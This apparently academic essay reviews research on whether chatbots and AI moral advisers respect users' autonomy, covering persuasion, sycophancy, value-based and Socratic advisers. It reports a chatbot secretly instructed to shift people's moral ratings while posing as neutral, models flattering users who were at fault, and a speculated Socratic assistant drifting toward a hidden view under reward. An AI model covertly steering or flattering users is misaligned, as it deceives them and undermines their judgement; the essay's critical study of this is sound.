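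Suppose a company had its chatbot discuss moral questions in a balanced way only because it found that this converted more people than one-sided argument. The chatbot might write exactly what the candid one writes. On Klenk's account the company would be manipulating Ruth, much as the plotter in Gorin's story manipulated the friend with good advice. But her judgement seems no less autonomous, since she would have the same reasons in front of her and do the same thinking. The company's motive matters more for what it will do later if balanced discussion stops converting people.

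The campaigning chatbot is different because its company's aim determines which reasons Ruth hears. She takes full part in the reasoning, so her judgement meets the participation requirement, but it probably fails the source requirement. If her values would have led her to keep eating meat from good farms, the chatbot was meant to keep her from hearing the case for doing so. Lara's objection to pushing can therefore apply to a chatbot that argues, but it has to rest on this selection of reasons and not on mental shortcuts.

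The reproachful chatbot is harder to judge because it appeals to a value Ruth already has. She did cry over the calf. If the message reminds her of that and she thinks again, it may help her follow her own values. If she gives in to stop feeling ashamed, she is acting on the shame instead of thinking the choice through.

It also matters whether Ruth asked for the scolding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation arguably supports her autonomy, though another way would have been better. The same goes for the scolding if Ruth switched it on herself after deciding to give up bacon, which would make it much like the monthly charity reminder.

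## Do conversations with AI systems change people's moral judgements?

Conversations with a chatbot do change people's moral judgements when someone has set it to argue for one side. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported in 2023 that a chatbot's opinion could influence people's answers to moral dilemmas, and later experiments found shifts that lasted at least two weeks. It is less clear what shifted, because most of these experiments recorded ratings on a scale, and people can change a rating without changing what they value or how they behave.

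### A coach with a hidden aim

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most direct tests. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong read short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. Forty-seven of them rated the acts a third time 14 to 16 days later.

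In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the person's rating of it. Its instructions were to raise ratings that began below the midpoint of 5 and lower those that began above it, with the direction chosen at random for ratings of exactly 5. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

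The persuading chatbot was instructed to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and never to reveal which way it was leading. It was to make people stricter by bringing up matters such as foreseeable harm and the duties of someone's role, or more lenient by bringing up the pressure the wrongdoer was under or the chance of putting things right. It was to do this through questions and comparisons, and to end every turn with a question. It would have looked to users much like a Socratic assistant.

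| Chatbot | People | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Pushed for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about other things | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 people appear in the strict row because the other 21 rated none of their four acts below the midpoint.

The participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. After the strict push, the average rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, but only the last figure differed significantly from the first. The lenient push had no significant effect on punishment, so on average people came to see some acts as less immoral without clearly wanting a lighter penalty for them.

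### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

Because the first rating determines which way the chatbot argues, regression to the mean can look like persuasion. Suppose a student would usually rate the manager at about 5, but gives a 4 on some days and a 6 on others for no particular reason. If she starts with a 4, the chatbot argues for strictness, and if she starts with a 6, it argues for leniency. Either way, her next rating will probably be closer to 5, so it will look as if the chatbot persuaded her. The control average doesn't reveal this, because it combines high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise.

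Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to change moved in both directions, so regression to the mean doesn't fully explain the immediate effect.

The two-week result is less reliable. By then, the control ratings that began above 5 had fallen significantly without any persuasion. Ratings after the lenient push stayed roughly level over the same period, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between them and the controls was narrowing. Some of the fall from 7.48 to 6.81 would have happened anyway, and we can't tell how much because this check compares the follow-up only with the ratings just after the chat. Choosing the direction of persuasion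 at random for each act would have avoided the problem.

The control chats were also five minutes about cats and dogs, which gave people no reason to reconsider the manager. A balanced discussion of the manager might have moved extreme ratings towards the middle even if the chatbot had no hidden aim. The control chatbot should have discussed the same act without favouring either side.

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but this probably rests on a mistake. For the strict push, they report enormous effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 1.58 just after the chat and 2.27 at the follow-up. When the same people give ratings before and after, *d* is often calculated as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. With 26 people, a *d* of 1.58 on that definition would give a *t* of about 8 and a *p*-value far below one in a million, but the reported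 *p*-value is 0.001. The numbers fit if 1.58 is the standard deviation itself. If 2.27 is also a standard deviation, dividing the average changes (1.25 and 1.48) by these figures gives a *d* of about 0.79 just after the chat and 0.65 two weeks later. Those effects are still sizeable, but the later one is smaller.

The evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is weak too. Teng and colleagues infer it from participants' ratings of the two chatbots, which were about equally likeable and convincing. Neither rating shows whether participants thought the chatbot had an aim. A participant could notice that all the questions leaned one way and still like the chatbot just as much.

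### Chatbots that follow a moral theory

Random assignment removes the worst of these problems. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a deontological one that reasoned from moral rules and a utilitarian one that reasoned from overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they were randomly assigned to one of the chatbots, discussed each dilemma with it, and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more.

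Half of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that would produce a better result overall. In the other half, the benefit is smaller, so rules and consequences both count against the act. The utilitarian score is how often a person rejects the harm when the benefit is small minus how often they reject it when the benefit is large. Someone who rejects it in nine of the ten small-benefit cases and five of the ten large-benefit cases scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The deontological score estimates how often a person rejects harm when they aren't deciding by consequences. For this person, it is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

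Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own theory and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean can't explain these gaps, since it would affect both groups alike. Because much of the difference remained after two weeks, the lasting effect that Teng and colleagues reported is also more believable.

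The participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time and may simply have remembered their earlier conclusions, so Lyu and colleagues overstate the change when they call it "deep internalization".

Lyu and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because it tested people on questions they hadn't discussed. 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or answered them alone, and then everyone was asked about 11 proposed policies. The rule-based chatbot made people more deontological, and through that change it lowered their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The list included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and tougher interrogation of terrorists, so people had become warier of approving anything new rather than moving to the left or the right. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect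 on any policy. These effects were estimated through the change in people's scores, which is weaker evidence than a plain difference between the groups' answers.

A single written counterargument from an AI system may be enough to reverse a person's moral judgement. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan whether it was appropriate to kill one person to save five, first by diverting a trolley and then by pushing a man off a footbridge. Each person then read arguments from ChatGPT for the opposite view. About 32 per cent reversed their answer in the trolley case and 37 per cent in the footbridge case. People answered on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so moving from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have switched after thinking again without the arguments.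 People who had been less confident were more likely to switch, while general trust in AI made no difference.

### Suggestions inside the user's own sentence

An AI system can shift opinions without discussing them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to favour one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

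Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a later study by several of the same researchers. More than 2,500 people took part, and the subjects were more divisive, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. After one participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

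Science News also reports that people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their opinions too, perhaps because a suggestion arrives while the writer is still working out what to think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) refers to research in which AI assistants led writers to take mental shortcuts and so learn less from writing. Whatever the mechanism, the shift among people who refused every suggestion weakens the argument that pushing moral values is acceptable because users can refuse.

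In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says the team warned people of the bias before or after they wrote, and "nothing helped". Naaman now turns to AI only after writing down some thoughts, so that he knows where the idea came from.

A different warning did make an AI less persuasive in conversation. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of views that most economists reject. It persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. People may ignore a general notice about bias but become more resistant when a warning names a side they dislike. The warning probably led people to resist some good arguments, since ChatGPT had been instructed to be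 truthful and to defend the expert consensus, so their resistance shouldn't be taken as a sign of good reasoning.

### Flattery

Some chatbots influence moral judgement by approving of whatever the user has already done, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

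Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. On seven-point scales, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's replies more highly. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these results. The final version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

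These figures show that a flattering chatbot is worse than a candid one, but not that it is worse than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot, using 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. In one task, people decided how much money to send to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before choosing.

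The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet conversations with it moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and the effect was about as large in moral tasks as in others. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the AI to drive these people further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't drive them apart.

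Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the AI and allowed for its flattery. Choices converged more when the AI gave more opposing arguments and more facts, but how long people chatted made no difference. This fits with Cheng and colleagues' findings, since more flattery led to worse results in both cases. But the setting probably matters too, because someone deciding how much to send a stranger has little pride at stake, unlike someone who describes a fight with her sister and wants to hear that she was right.

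Flattery is a difficult case for Lara's argument because it seems to defer to the user's own view. But a user's view of a quarrel with her sister isn't one of her values. If she cares about treating her sister fairly and a chatbot discusses only her own side, she may fail to apply that value.

### Real money and real signatures

Moral judgements matter mostly because people act on them, but few of these experiments measured actions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) did so in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and had them decide in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Including the human advisers, 572 people took part.

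Participants thought the AI was much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and said it had changed their minds slightly more. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The advice may still have had an effect, because the results are compatible with the AI lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by about £1, and an average can stay the same while individuals change their donations in opposite directions.

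The most likely reason for the small effect is that nobody had told the AI to persuade. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the person it was talking to. What a model says it would do in a dilemma may therefore be a poor guide to what it will advise.

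When an AI is instructed to persuade, it can change what people do. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used information about what a donation would achieve. People gave away 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus after talking to it than after talking to professional canvassers. A £1 bonus is easier to give away than a larger sum, but that helped the canvassers too.

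*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations also made people's attitudes more favourable, but the two effects were uncorrelated, so researchers have to measure behaviour directly to find out whether a chatbot changes it.

### What a changed rating shows about values

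Suppose a student in Hong Kong rates the manager's favouritism at 8 before the chat and 6 after it. She may have thought of something she had overlooked, such as pressure from the manager's family. She may be using the scale differently because the discussion reminded her of far worse things that deserve an 8. She may have sensed that the conversation was supposed to make a difference and changed her rating to comply. Or she may now care less about fairness. Her values have changed only in the last case, so the lower rating does not by itself show that they changed.

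Teng and colleagues' title refers to changes in moral values, but their results don't establish that. If the student cared less about fairness, she should also become more lenient about favouritism that the chatbot never mentioned, such as a player who passes only to his friends. Lyu and colleagues came closest to testing this with their policy questions, and they found an effect for one chatbot but not the other. A change that lasts two weeks can't be just a passing mood or politeness, but a student who had learned a relevant fact could also remember it for two weeks.

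A change in behaviour also doesn't show whether someone's moral judgements have changed. A person who gives more after learning what a mosquito net costs may have cared about children with malaria all along, and acted differently only because she had new information.

Small shifts in moral judgement deserve attention even if they don't change anyone's deepest values. A juror who comes to see an act as half a point less wrong may vote differently, even if her commitment to justice hasn't changed.

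### Why an effect does not prove disrespect

Even a real change in someone's values wouldn't prove that a chatbot had failed to respect their autonomy. Ruth's friend greatly changed her view of meat, but only by giving her a good argument. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the AI made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so at least part of its influence was ordinary learning. Conversely, a chatbot that tries to shame a user into giving up bacon fails to respect her autonomy even if she ignores it.

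The objection to Teng and colleagues' chatbot concerns how it chose which points to raise. A student who rated the teacher with the ruler at 4 would hear about harm to the child, but if she had rated him at 6, she would have heard about the pressure he was under. Both points are relevant, but the chatbot selected between them using a hidden rule that didn't depend on her reasons for the rating. So although she took part in the reasoning, her judgement probably failed the source requirement, as Ruth's did with the campaigning chatbot. This would be just as true if her rating had stayed at 4.

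With one more rating, the researchers could have tried something like Christman's test, which asks whether a person would still accept a value after learning how she came to have it. After the two weeks, they could have told each student the rule, shown her the considerations it had kept from her, and checked whether she went back to her first rating.

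## Is advice based on the user's own values enough?

The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment followed a rule that ignored the student's values when it chose which points to raise, whereas a value-based adviser would start from those values.

### From a ranking to a recommendation

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed software that would monitor, prompt and advise people on their moral behaviour. The user would choose values from a list and rank them, and the software would recommend whatever fitted the ranking best. According to O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, the software would also warn users when stress or lack of sleep was likely to affect their judgement, ask whether they expected to feel ashamed afterwards, and tell them when they were falling short of a goal.

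In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) compare their artificial adviser to a restaurant app. The app gathers facts about the city, sorts them by the user's criteria, such as price and distance, and shows the best match. Their adviser would do the same with moral criteria. If someone who cares about the environment wanted to throw away a cup, the adviser would check what the cup was made of and where the contents of each bin went. Users who couldn't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from the answers.

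This adviser is modelled on the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth used in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. On Firth's theory, calling an act wrong means roughly that an imaginary being would react to it in a certain way. This being knows every non-moral fact, can picture all the facts at once, has no interests or passions that could bias it, judges consistently, and is otherwise an ordinary person. Software can't consider every fact, so Giubilini and Savulescu would let the user's values decide which ones matter. Their adviser's verdicts would all take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", whereas Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict.

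Suppose Ruth's mother is cooking lamb for Easter. Ruth ranks animal suffering first, family custom second and taste third. The adviser looks up how the farm treats its animals and writes, "If you put animal suffering above family custom and taste, you ought not to eat the lamb."

But a ranking doesn't always determine what to do. Suppose the adviser scores each choice from 0 to 10 on each value, multiplies each score by that value's weight, and adds up the results.

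| Choice | Animal suffering | Family custom | Taste | Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Total with weights of 40%, 35% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the lamb | 2 | 10 | 9 | 5.8 | 6.55 |
| Refuse it | 10 | 3 | 4 | 6.7 | 6.05 |

Both sets of weights fit Ruth's ranking but lead to opposite advice. If she gave only the ranking, whoever chose the weights decided what she should do about the lamb. The adviser could avoid this by asking Ruth for the weights, or by telling her that her ranking doesn't settle the question.

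The weights are one case of a general problem. O'Neill and colleagues argue that other people's values always influence an adviser's design, including the order in which it lists the options, and they doubt that a user could ever confirm that the advice followed from her own values.

### Surprising advice

Giubilini and Savulescu claim that their adviser would respect people's autonomy and even increase it. Shoppers who care about hens often choose eggs by the picture on the box because they have no time to find out more. With the adviser's help, they could buy the eggs that best fit their own values. This argument is convincing, though limited. If Ruth sets the weights as well as the ranking, the adviser meets the source requirement.

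They also expect the adviser to make people think, because some of its advice will surprise them. Here they draw on reflective equilibrium, an idea associated with John Rawls. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and adjusts either until they fit. She does this within one moral outlook in the narrow version, and also compares that outlook with its rivals in the wide version.

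In their example, a user wants to do as much good as possible and learns that he ought to give away half his income. He might decide to give a third and soften his principle to match, which would be a narrow adjustment. Or he might conclude that such a demanding theory can't be right and look for another one, which would bring him closer to wide equilibrium. Similarly, if the adviser told Ruth that her usual eggs caused more suffering than the lamb, she could give up the eggs or decide that suffering isn't all she cares about when it comes to animals.

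Lara and Deckers think people rarely change their moral values, and would be even less likely to do so once a machine they trusted had based its advice on those values. They point out that Savulescu and Maslen themselves worried that such a machine might encourage deference rather than "deeper reflection".

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) predicts almost the opposite, that people will accept the advice they like and reject the rest. It cites experiments in which people were more willing to act on an AI's judgement when it matched their existing moral and political views. If the software also learned from what its users accepted, it might end up giving them only the advice they wanted. Both predictions could be true of different users, or of the same user on different questions. Users who always obey the advice, or who dismiss whatever surprises them, get no closer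 to reflective equilibrium.

### Following the advice without following the reasoning

Lara and Deckers also object that a user need not understand how the advice follows from her values. If the machine broke down, her decisions might be little better than before she had it. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of Flora, whose grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken dish. Flora's adviser tells her to eat it, and she does. If she never thinks about the effort her grandmother made or how her grandmother would feel if she refused, she has done the right thing without understanding why it was right.

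Flora's case shows that an adviser can meet the source requirement but fail the participation requirement. The advice about the chicken was based on her values, but she took no part in the reasoning that led from those values to the advice.

This failure also weakens the argument from reflective equilibrium. When the advice about eggs surprises Ruth, she needs to know whether it depends on her ranking, on a fact about hens, or on how the software compares many small animals with one large one. She can't tell what to revise without seeing these steps, so the adviser can help her reflect only if it shows them and she reads them.

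Giubilini and Savulescu could easily add that to their design. O'Neill and colleagues feared that the computations would be too complex for anyone to understand, but a chatbot can now set out an argument from Ruth's values to a conclusion, and she can judge that argument without understanding the computations behind it. If she checks each step and would reject a bad one, she takes a real part in the reasoning. Lara would still prefer an assistant that made Ruth attempt an answer first. That might well teach her more, but a person who carefully checks and accepts someone else's argument has surely made the judgement her own.

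### Values that change between Monday and Thursday

Everything so far assumes that Ruth has settled values to report. Liu and colleagues deny that people have such values, citing research in moral psychology. On their view, people partly construct their values as they choose, depending on the situation and the options in front of them, so a user could never enter "true" values free of these effects. They conclude that a user would be taking advice from an expert with only "a transient and noisy snapshot of my values", and so would not be governing herself.

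In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how noisy one such snapshot might be. They asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. For example, one patient would gain ten years of life and had an elderly dependent, while the other would gain twenty and had none. People nearly always gave the same answer on easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, but on controversial pairs they departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average.

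If someone gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, an adviser that asks her the same question on two different days will get different answers about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). People were also less consistent on pairs they found difficult, so an adviser would get its least reliable information on the kind of question where people most want advice.

These results don't show that people lack stable values. Someone who cares equally about need and benefit might choose differently on different days because the patients' claims are nearly equal. An adviser could handle this by asking several times and pointing out conflicting answers. Liu and colleagues' deeper claim, that values take shape as people choose, is harder to answer, but it doesn't rule out advice either. If Ruth is still working out how much Easter lunch with her family matters to her, an adviser can show her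 what each answer would commit her to. But it can't honestly give her a single verdict and call it the result of her values.

### An adviser trained on the user's past

Giubilini and Savulescu later accepted part of this criticism. In the paper that criticised robots tied to a fixed moral framework, they and three co-authors objected that earlier advisers, including their own, relied on a static set of values. They propose iSAGE, short for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics", a language model that would be trained on data the user chooses about herself. This might include her reflections on ethics, social media posts, answers to moral questionnaires and evidence of her behaviour, and new data could keep the model up to date.

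iSAGE would also advise Ruth differently, by telling her that the kind of person who made her past choices puts some values above others and "would therefore likely make decision a instead of decision b". It would state how confident it was and explain which evidence it had used. The earlier adviser told Ruth what followed from principles she accepted, but iSAGE would predict what someone with her past would do, and people often predict correctly that they will do something they think is wrong.

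Ruth's record might show that she ate bacon almost every Saturday for years. She might value the taste more than the pigs, or she might value the pigs more and lack self-control, and her purchases would look the same either way. The record of Frankfurt's unwilling addict would be even more misleading, since it would be full of evidence that he wanted the drug.

The example that Giubilini and colleagues use to recommend iSAGE has the same ambiguity. Alex cares about her family, but her new job keeps her away from them. iSAGE detects the longer gaps between visits from her calendar and email, and suggests video calls. It also reports that family has become a less dominant value for her over the past year, compared with her career. The suggestion assumes that Alex is failing to live by her values, while the report assumes that her values have changed. Her calendar can't show which is right,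 and both may be wrong if she is working long hours to pay her rent.

Giubilini and colleagues reply that Alex can reject the description, and that even rejecting it may teach her something about herself. This is a good use for the system, provided it presents the gap as a question for her to answer. They also acknowledge that the system might bias people's development and make its own predictions come true. Suppose iSAGE tells Ruth that she is the kind of person who eats meat with her family, and she believes it. iSAGE then records each lunch where she eats meat with them, which makes its next prediction more confident.

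Old evidence can also outweigh recent evidence. If a friend's argument changed Ruth's mind last month, an adviser that gave equal weight to ten years of messages about roast dinners would base its advice mostly on values she no longer holds. But one that counted only the last month might mistake a brief enthusiasm for a lasting change. Somebody has to decide how quickly old evidence should count for less, and that decision could determine the advice just as the weights did at Easter.

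### Tests of how well models represent one person

Giubilini and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had tested language models for this purpose. Later studies have tested parts of the idea.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then had the model and the person answer the same new questions. The 19 studies covered topics from politics and fairness to luxury goods. These "digital twins" had an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect. A model given only 14 demographic facts about the person, such as age, religion and political party, scored 0.746. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

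The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was still weak, at 0.20 compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. An adviser this accurate would mostly be advising a typical woman of Ruth's age, religion and politics, however much she had told it about herself. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that information about people's identity helped models mainly with values easily associated with a social group, such as religiosity and views on gender roles, and less with trust in institutions or views about democracy.

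*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well a model could infer people's values from their conversations. Twenty young adults chatted with an AI companion for about a month, and a model then used each person's conversations to fill in a questionnaire about 19 basic values as if it were that person. Its ratings matched the person's own exactly 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. Random guessing on the six-point scale would give about 17 per cent exact matches and between 33 and 50 per cent within one point.

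Some of the errors came from assuming that users didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. He began to doubt his own answer after reading the model's explanation that this was "not really something I think about". A woman who had rated caring for nature 5 also received a 2. She thought this was fair because she did little about it, though she still said she cared a lot. The questionnaire was also imperfect, and a quarter of the participants preferred the model's chart of their values to their own, including one who had misread some of the questions.

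By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values. That confidence is a problem if a fluent but mistaken explanation can persuade people that they don't care about something. An adviser that misread Ruth's values could convince her that its reading was correct, and it would then appear to have been right.

An adviser that knew Ruth's values would still have to apply them well. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this step by giving models people's value profiles and 1,501 situations in which values conflict. Models did better when the system first selected the values relevant to the question than when it supplied the whole profile, though the gains varied with the user's priorities. This method reduces Ruth's autonomy, because software selects which of her values bear on Easter lunch. She should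 be able to see which ones it selected and add any it left out.

### When the user's values are bad

Suppose a landlord ranks loyalty to his own ethnic group above everything else and asks whether to let a flat to a foreign family. An adviser that represented his values perfectly would tell him to turn them away. O'Neill and colleagues therefore distinguish between aligning a person's decisions with their core values and improving those decisions morally. Better alignment also improves the decisions morally if the person's core values are roughly right, but it makes the person behave worse if those values are badly wrong, as the landlord's are.

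Giubilini and Savulescu would deal with this by adding "moral filters", basic limits on the principles a user could enter. A panel of moral experts might set these limits, which would stop the adviser from ever recommending acts such as killing or stealing. They admit that killing or stealing is sometimes right, but think such cases are rare enough for users to manage without advice. They argue that the filters don't depend on any theory of objective morality, because liberal societies already enforce similar rules on people who disagree with them.

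Liu and colleagues object that setting the filters means favouring some moral principles over others, and that even simple filters cause problems. A rule against racial discrimination would stop the landlord, but it might also block a user who wanted to support minority-owned businesses. Ruth's question raises the same problem. If the filter against killing covers animals, her adviser can never recommend the lamb, whatever her values are. If it doesn't, the designers have already decided that killing a lamb is much less serious than killing a person. Most people would agree, but the judgement is still the designers' rather than Ruth's.

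So filters do bring back some of the designer's values. How much this matters for autonomy depends on what the filter does. A solicitor who refuses to help with a fraud doesn't take over the client's judgement, and an adviser that told the landlord "I won't help with that" would still leave him to judge for himself. A filter that secretly removed the option his principles favoured would be worse, because the adviser would still tell him "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", and that would be false.

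Giubilini and Savulescu think moral relativism is indefensible and describe an adviser that works from each user's values as a first step away from it. Ideally, it would be "a moral adviser and perhaps even persuader" and would help people develop more objective moral codes. Persuading the landlord to care about strangers would be good, and if the adviser gave him honest arguments, he could weigh them for himself. But if its designers had selected those arguments to make him agree with them, the adviser would be pushing him, much as the campaigning chatbot pushed Ruth. Users would at least need to know when the software had stopped working out what their values imply and started trying to change those values.

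## Can an AI system that only asks questions stay neutral?

A Socratic assistant should avoid this kind of persuasion, because it leaves the conclusion to the user. Lara and Deckers modelled it on Plato's Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife for other people's ideas. The user first answers a moral question, then the assistant looks for weaknesses in the answer, and the user decides what to conclude.

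### Six functions and a later addition

Lara and Deckers give the assistant six functions.

- Empirical support: it checks whether a judgement depends on a false factual claim.
- Conceptual clarity: it points out when the user relies on a word with several meanings, such as "person" or "death".
- Logic: it looks for fallacies and contradictions, and asks for an ultimate principle that makes the user's judgements fit together.
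- Ethical plausibility: it explains what the main moral theories imply, and tells the user when her view is far from common sense or the law.
- Awareness of personal limitations: it uses sensors to warn her when hunger, tiredness or noise may be affecting her judgement.
- Carrying out decisions: once she has decided, it helps her put the decision into practice, much as medical software helps doctors plan a treatment.

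So the assistant also supplies facts and practical advice, but it doesn't recommend a moral judgement.

Suppose Ruth tells the assistant one evening that eating bacon is natural, so it's fine as long as the pig had a good life. The assistant asks what she knows about the pigs whose bacon she buys, and she admits she is going by the word "farmhouse" on the packet. It asks what she means by a good life, and whether a life can be good if it ends at six months. She isn't sure. When it asks whether everything natural is fine, she thinks of revenge and drops the argument that eating bacon is natural. The assistant explains that a utilitarian would worry mostly about how much the pig suffered, that a defender of animal rights would object to killing it at all, and that the law and most people accept killing pigs for food. It asks which of these views she finds hardest to answer. When she mentions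 that she hasn't eaten since noon, it suggests continuing after breakfast. The next day she decides to buy pork only from farms she has checked, and the assistant finds three butchers who name their suppliers.

In 2021 Lara named the assistant SocrAI and added another function, cognitive empathy, which is the ability to work out how someone else thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help them. SocrAI might use virtual reality to show Ruth the slaughterhouse as a worker there sees it.

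The philosopher Jon Rueda said in *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (Nautilus, 2023) that nobody had developed SocrAI commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara. Anyone can now get something similar by telling a general-purpose chatbot to ask questions without giving opinions.

### Neutral about conclusions, strict about reasoning

Lara wants SocrAI to be neutral so that the designer's values don't direct the process. SocrAI would therefore favour no substantive values (views about what is right or good), but it would hold users firmly to procedural values such as consistency, precise concepts and accurate facts. Ruth could conclude that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, but she couldn't defend either view with a false belief about pigs.

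Lara expects this to make SocrAI easier to build. Moral principles often conflict, so a designer who programs in several has to decide which takes priority, whereas standards of good argument rarely conflict. Users should also be more willing to take part if they don't fear the assistant is leading them to some doctrine. SocrAI could learn safely from experience because it is designed only to improve arguments, so it couldn't learn to recommend something wrong. It might learn, for example, that people become more precise when it follows their vague ideas through to the end instead of correcting them.

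The claim about learning seems too optimistic. Suppose the developer rewards SocrAI whenever users produce more rigorous arguments, and the clearest published arguments about meat favor vegetarianism. SocrAI could then raise its score by leading users toward vegetarianism, even though nobody had given it a view about meat. Users who trusted it to be neutral would be less likely to notice.

### Leading people with questions

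In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates gets a boy who has never studied geometry to work out how to double the area of a square. Socrates mostly asks questions, but he knows the answer and his questions lead to it. A designer can also have a chatbot steer a discussion in a chosen direction, as Teng and colleagues did when they instructed one to raise or lower people's moral ratings.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) point out in *Rage against the authority machines* that asking someone whether she is sure she wants the steak and not the vegan pizza can convey a moral view as clearly as stating it. One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions also implies a claim: "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" Ruth can at least see what that question implies and ask for the evidence.

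Bias is harder to notice when an assistant asks only fair questions but asks one side more of them. Suppose 100 meat-eaters and 100 vegetarians each talk to an assistant, and each fair question leads one in five of those who still hold their original view to switch sides. If the assistant asks the meat-eaters five questions and the vegetarians one, about 67 meat-eaters (1 − 0.8⁵) and 20 vegetarians will switch, leaving 147 vegetarians and 53 meat-eaters. If it asked everyone five questions, about 67 people would switch in each direction and the groups would stay the same size.

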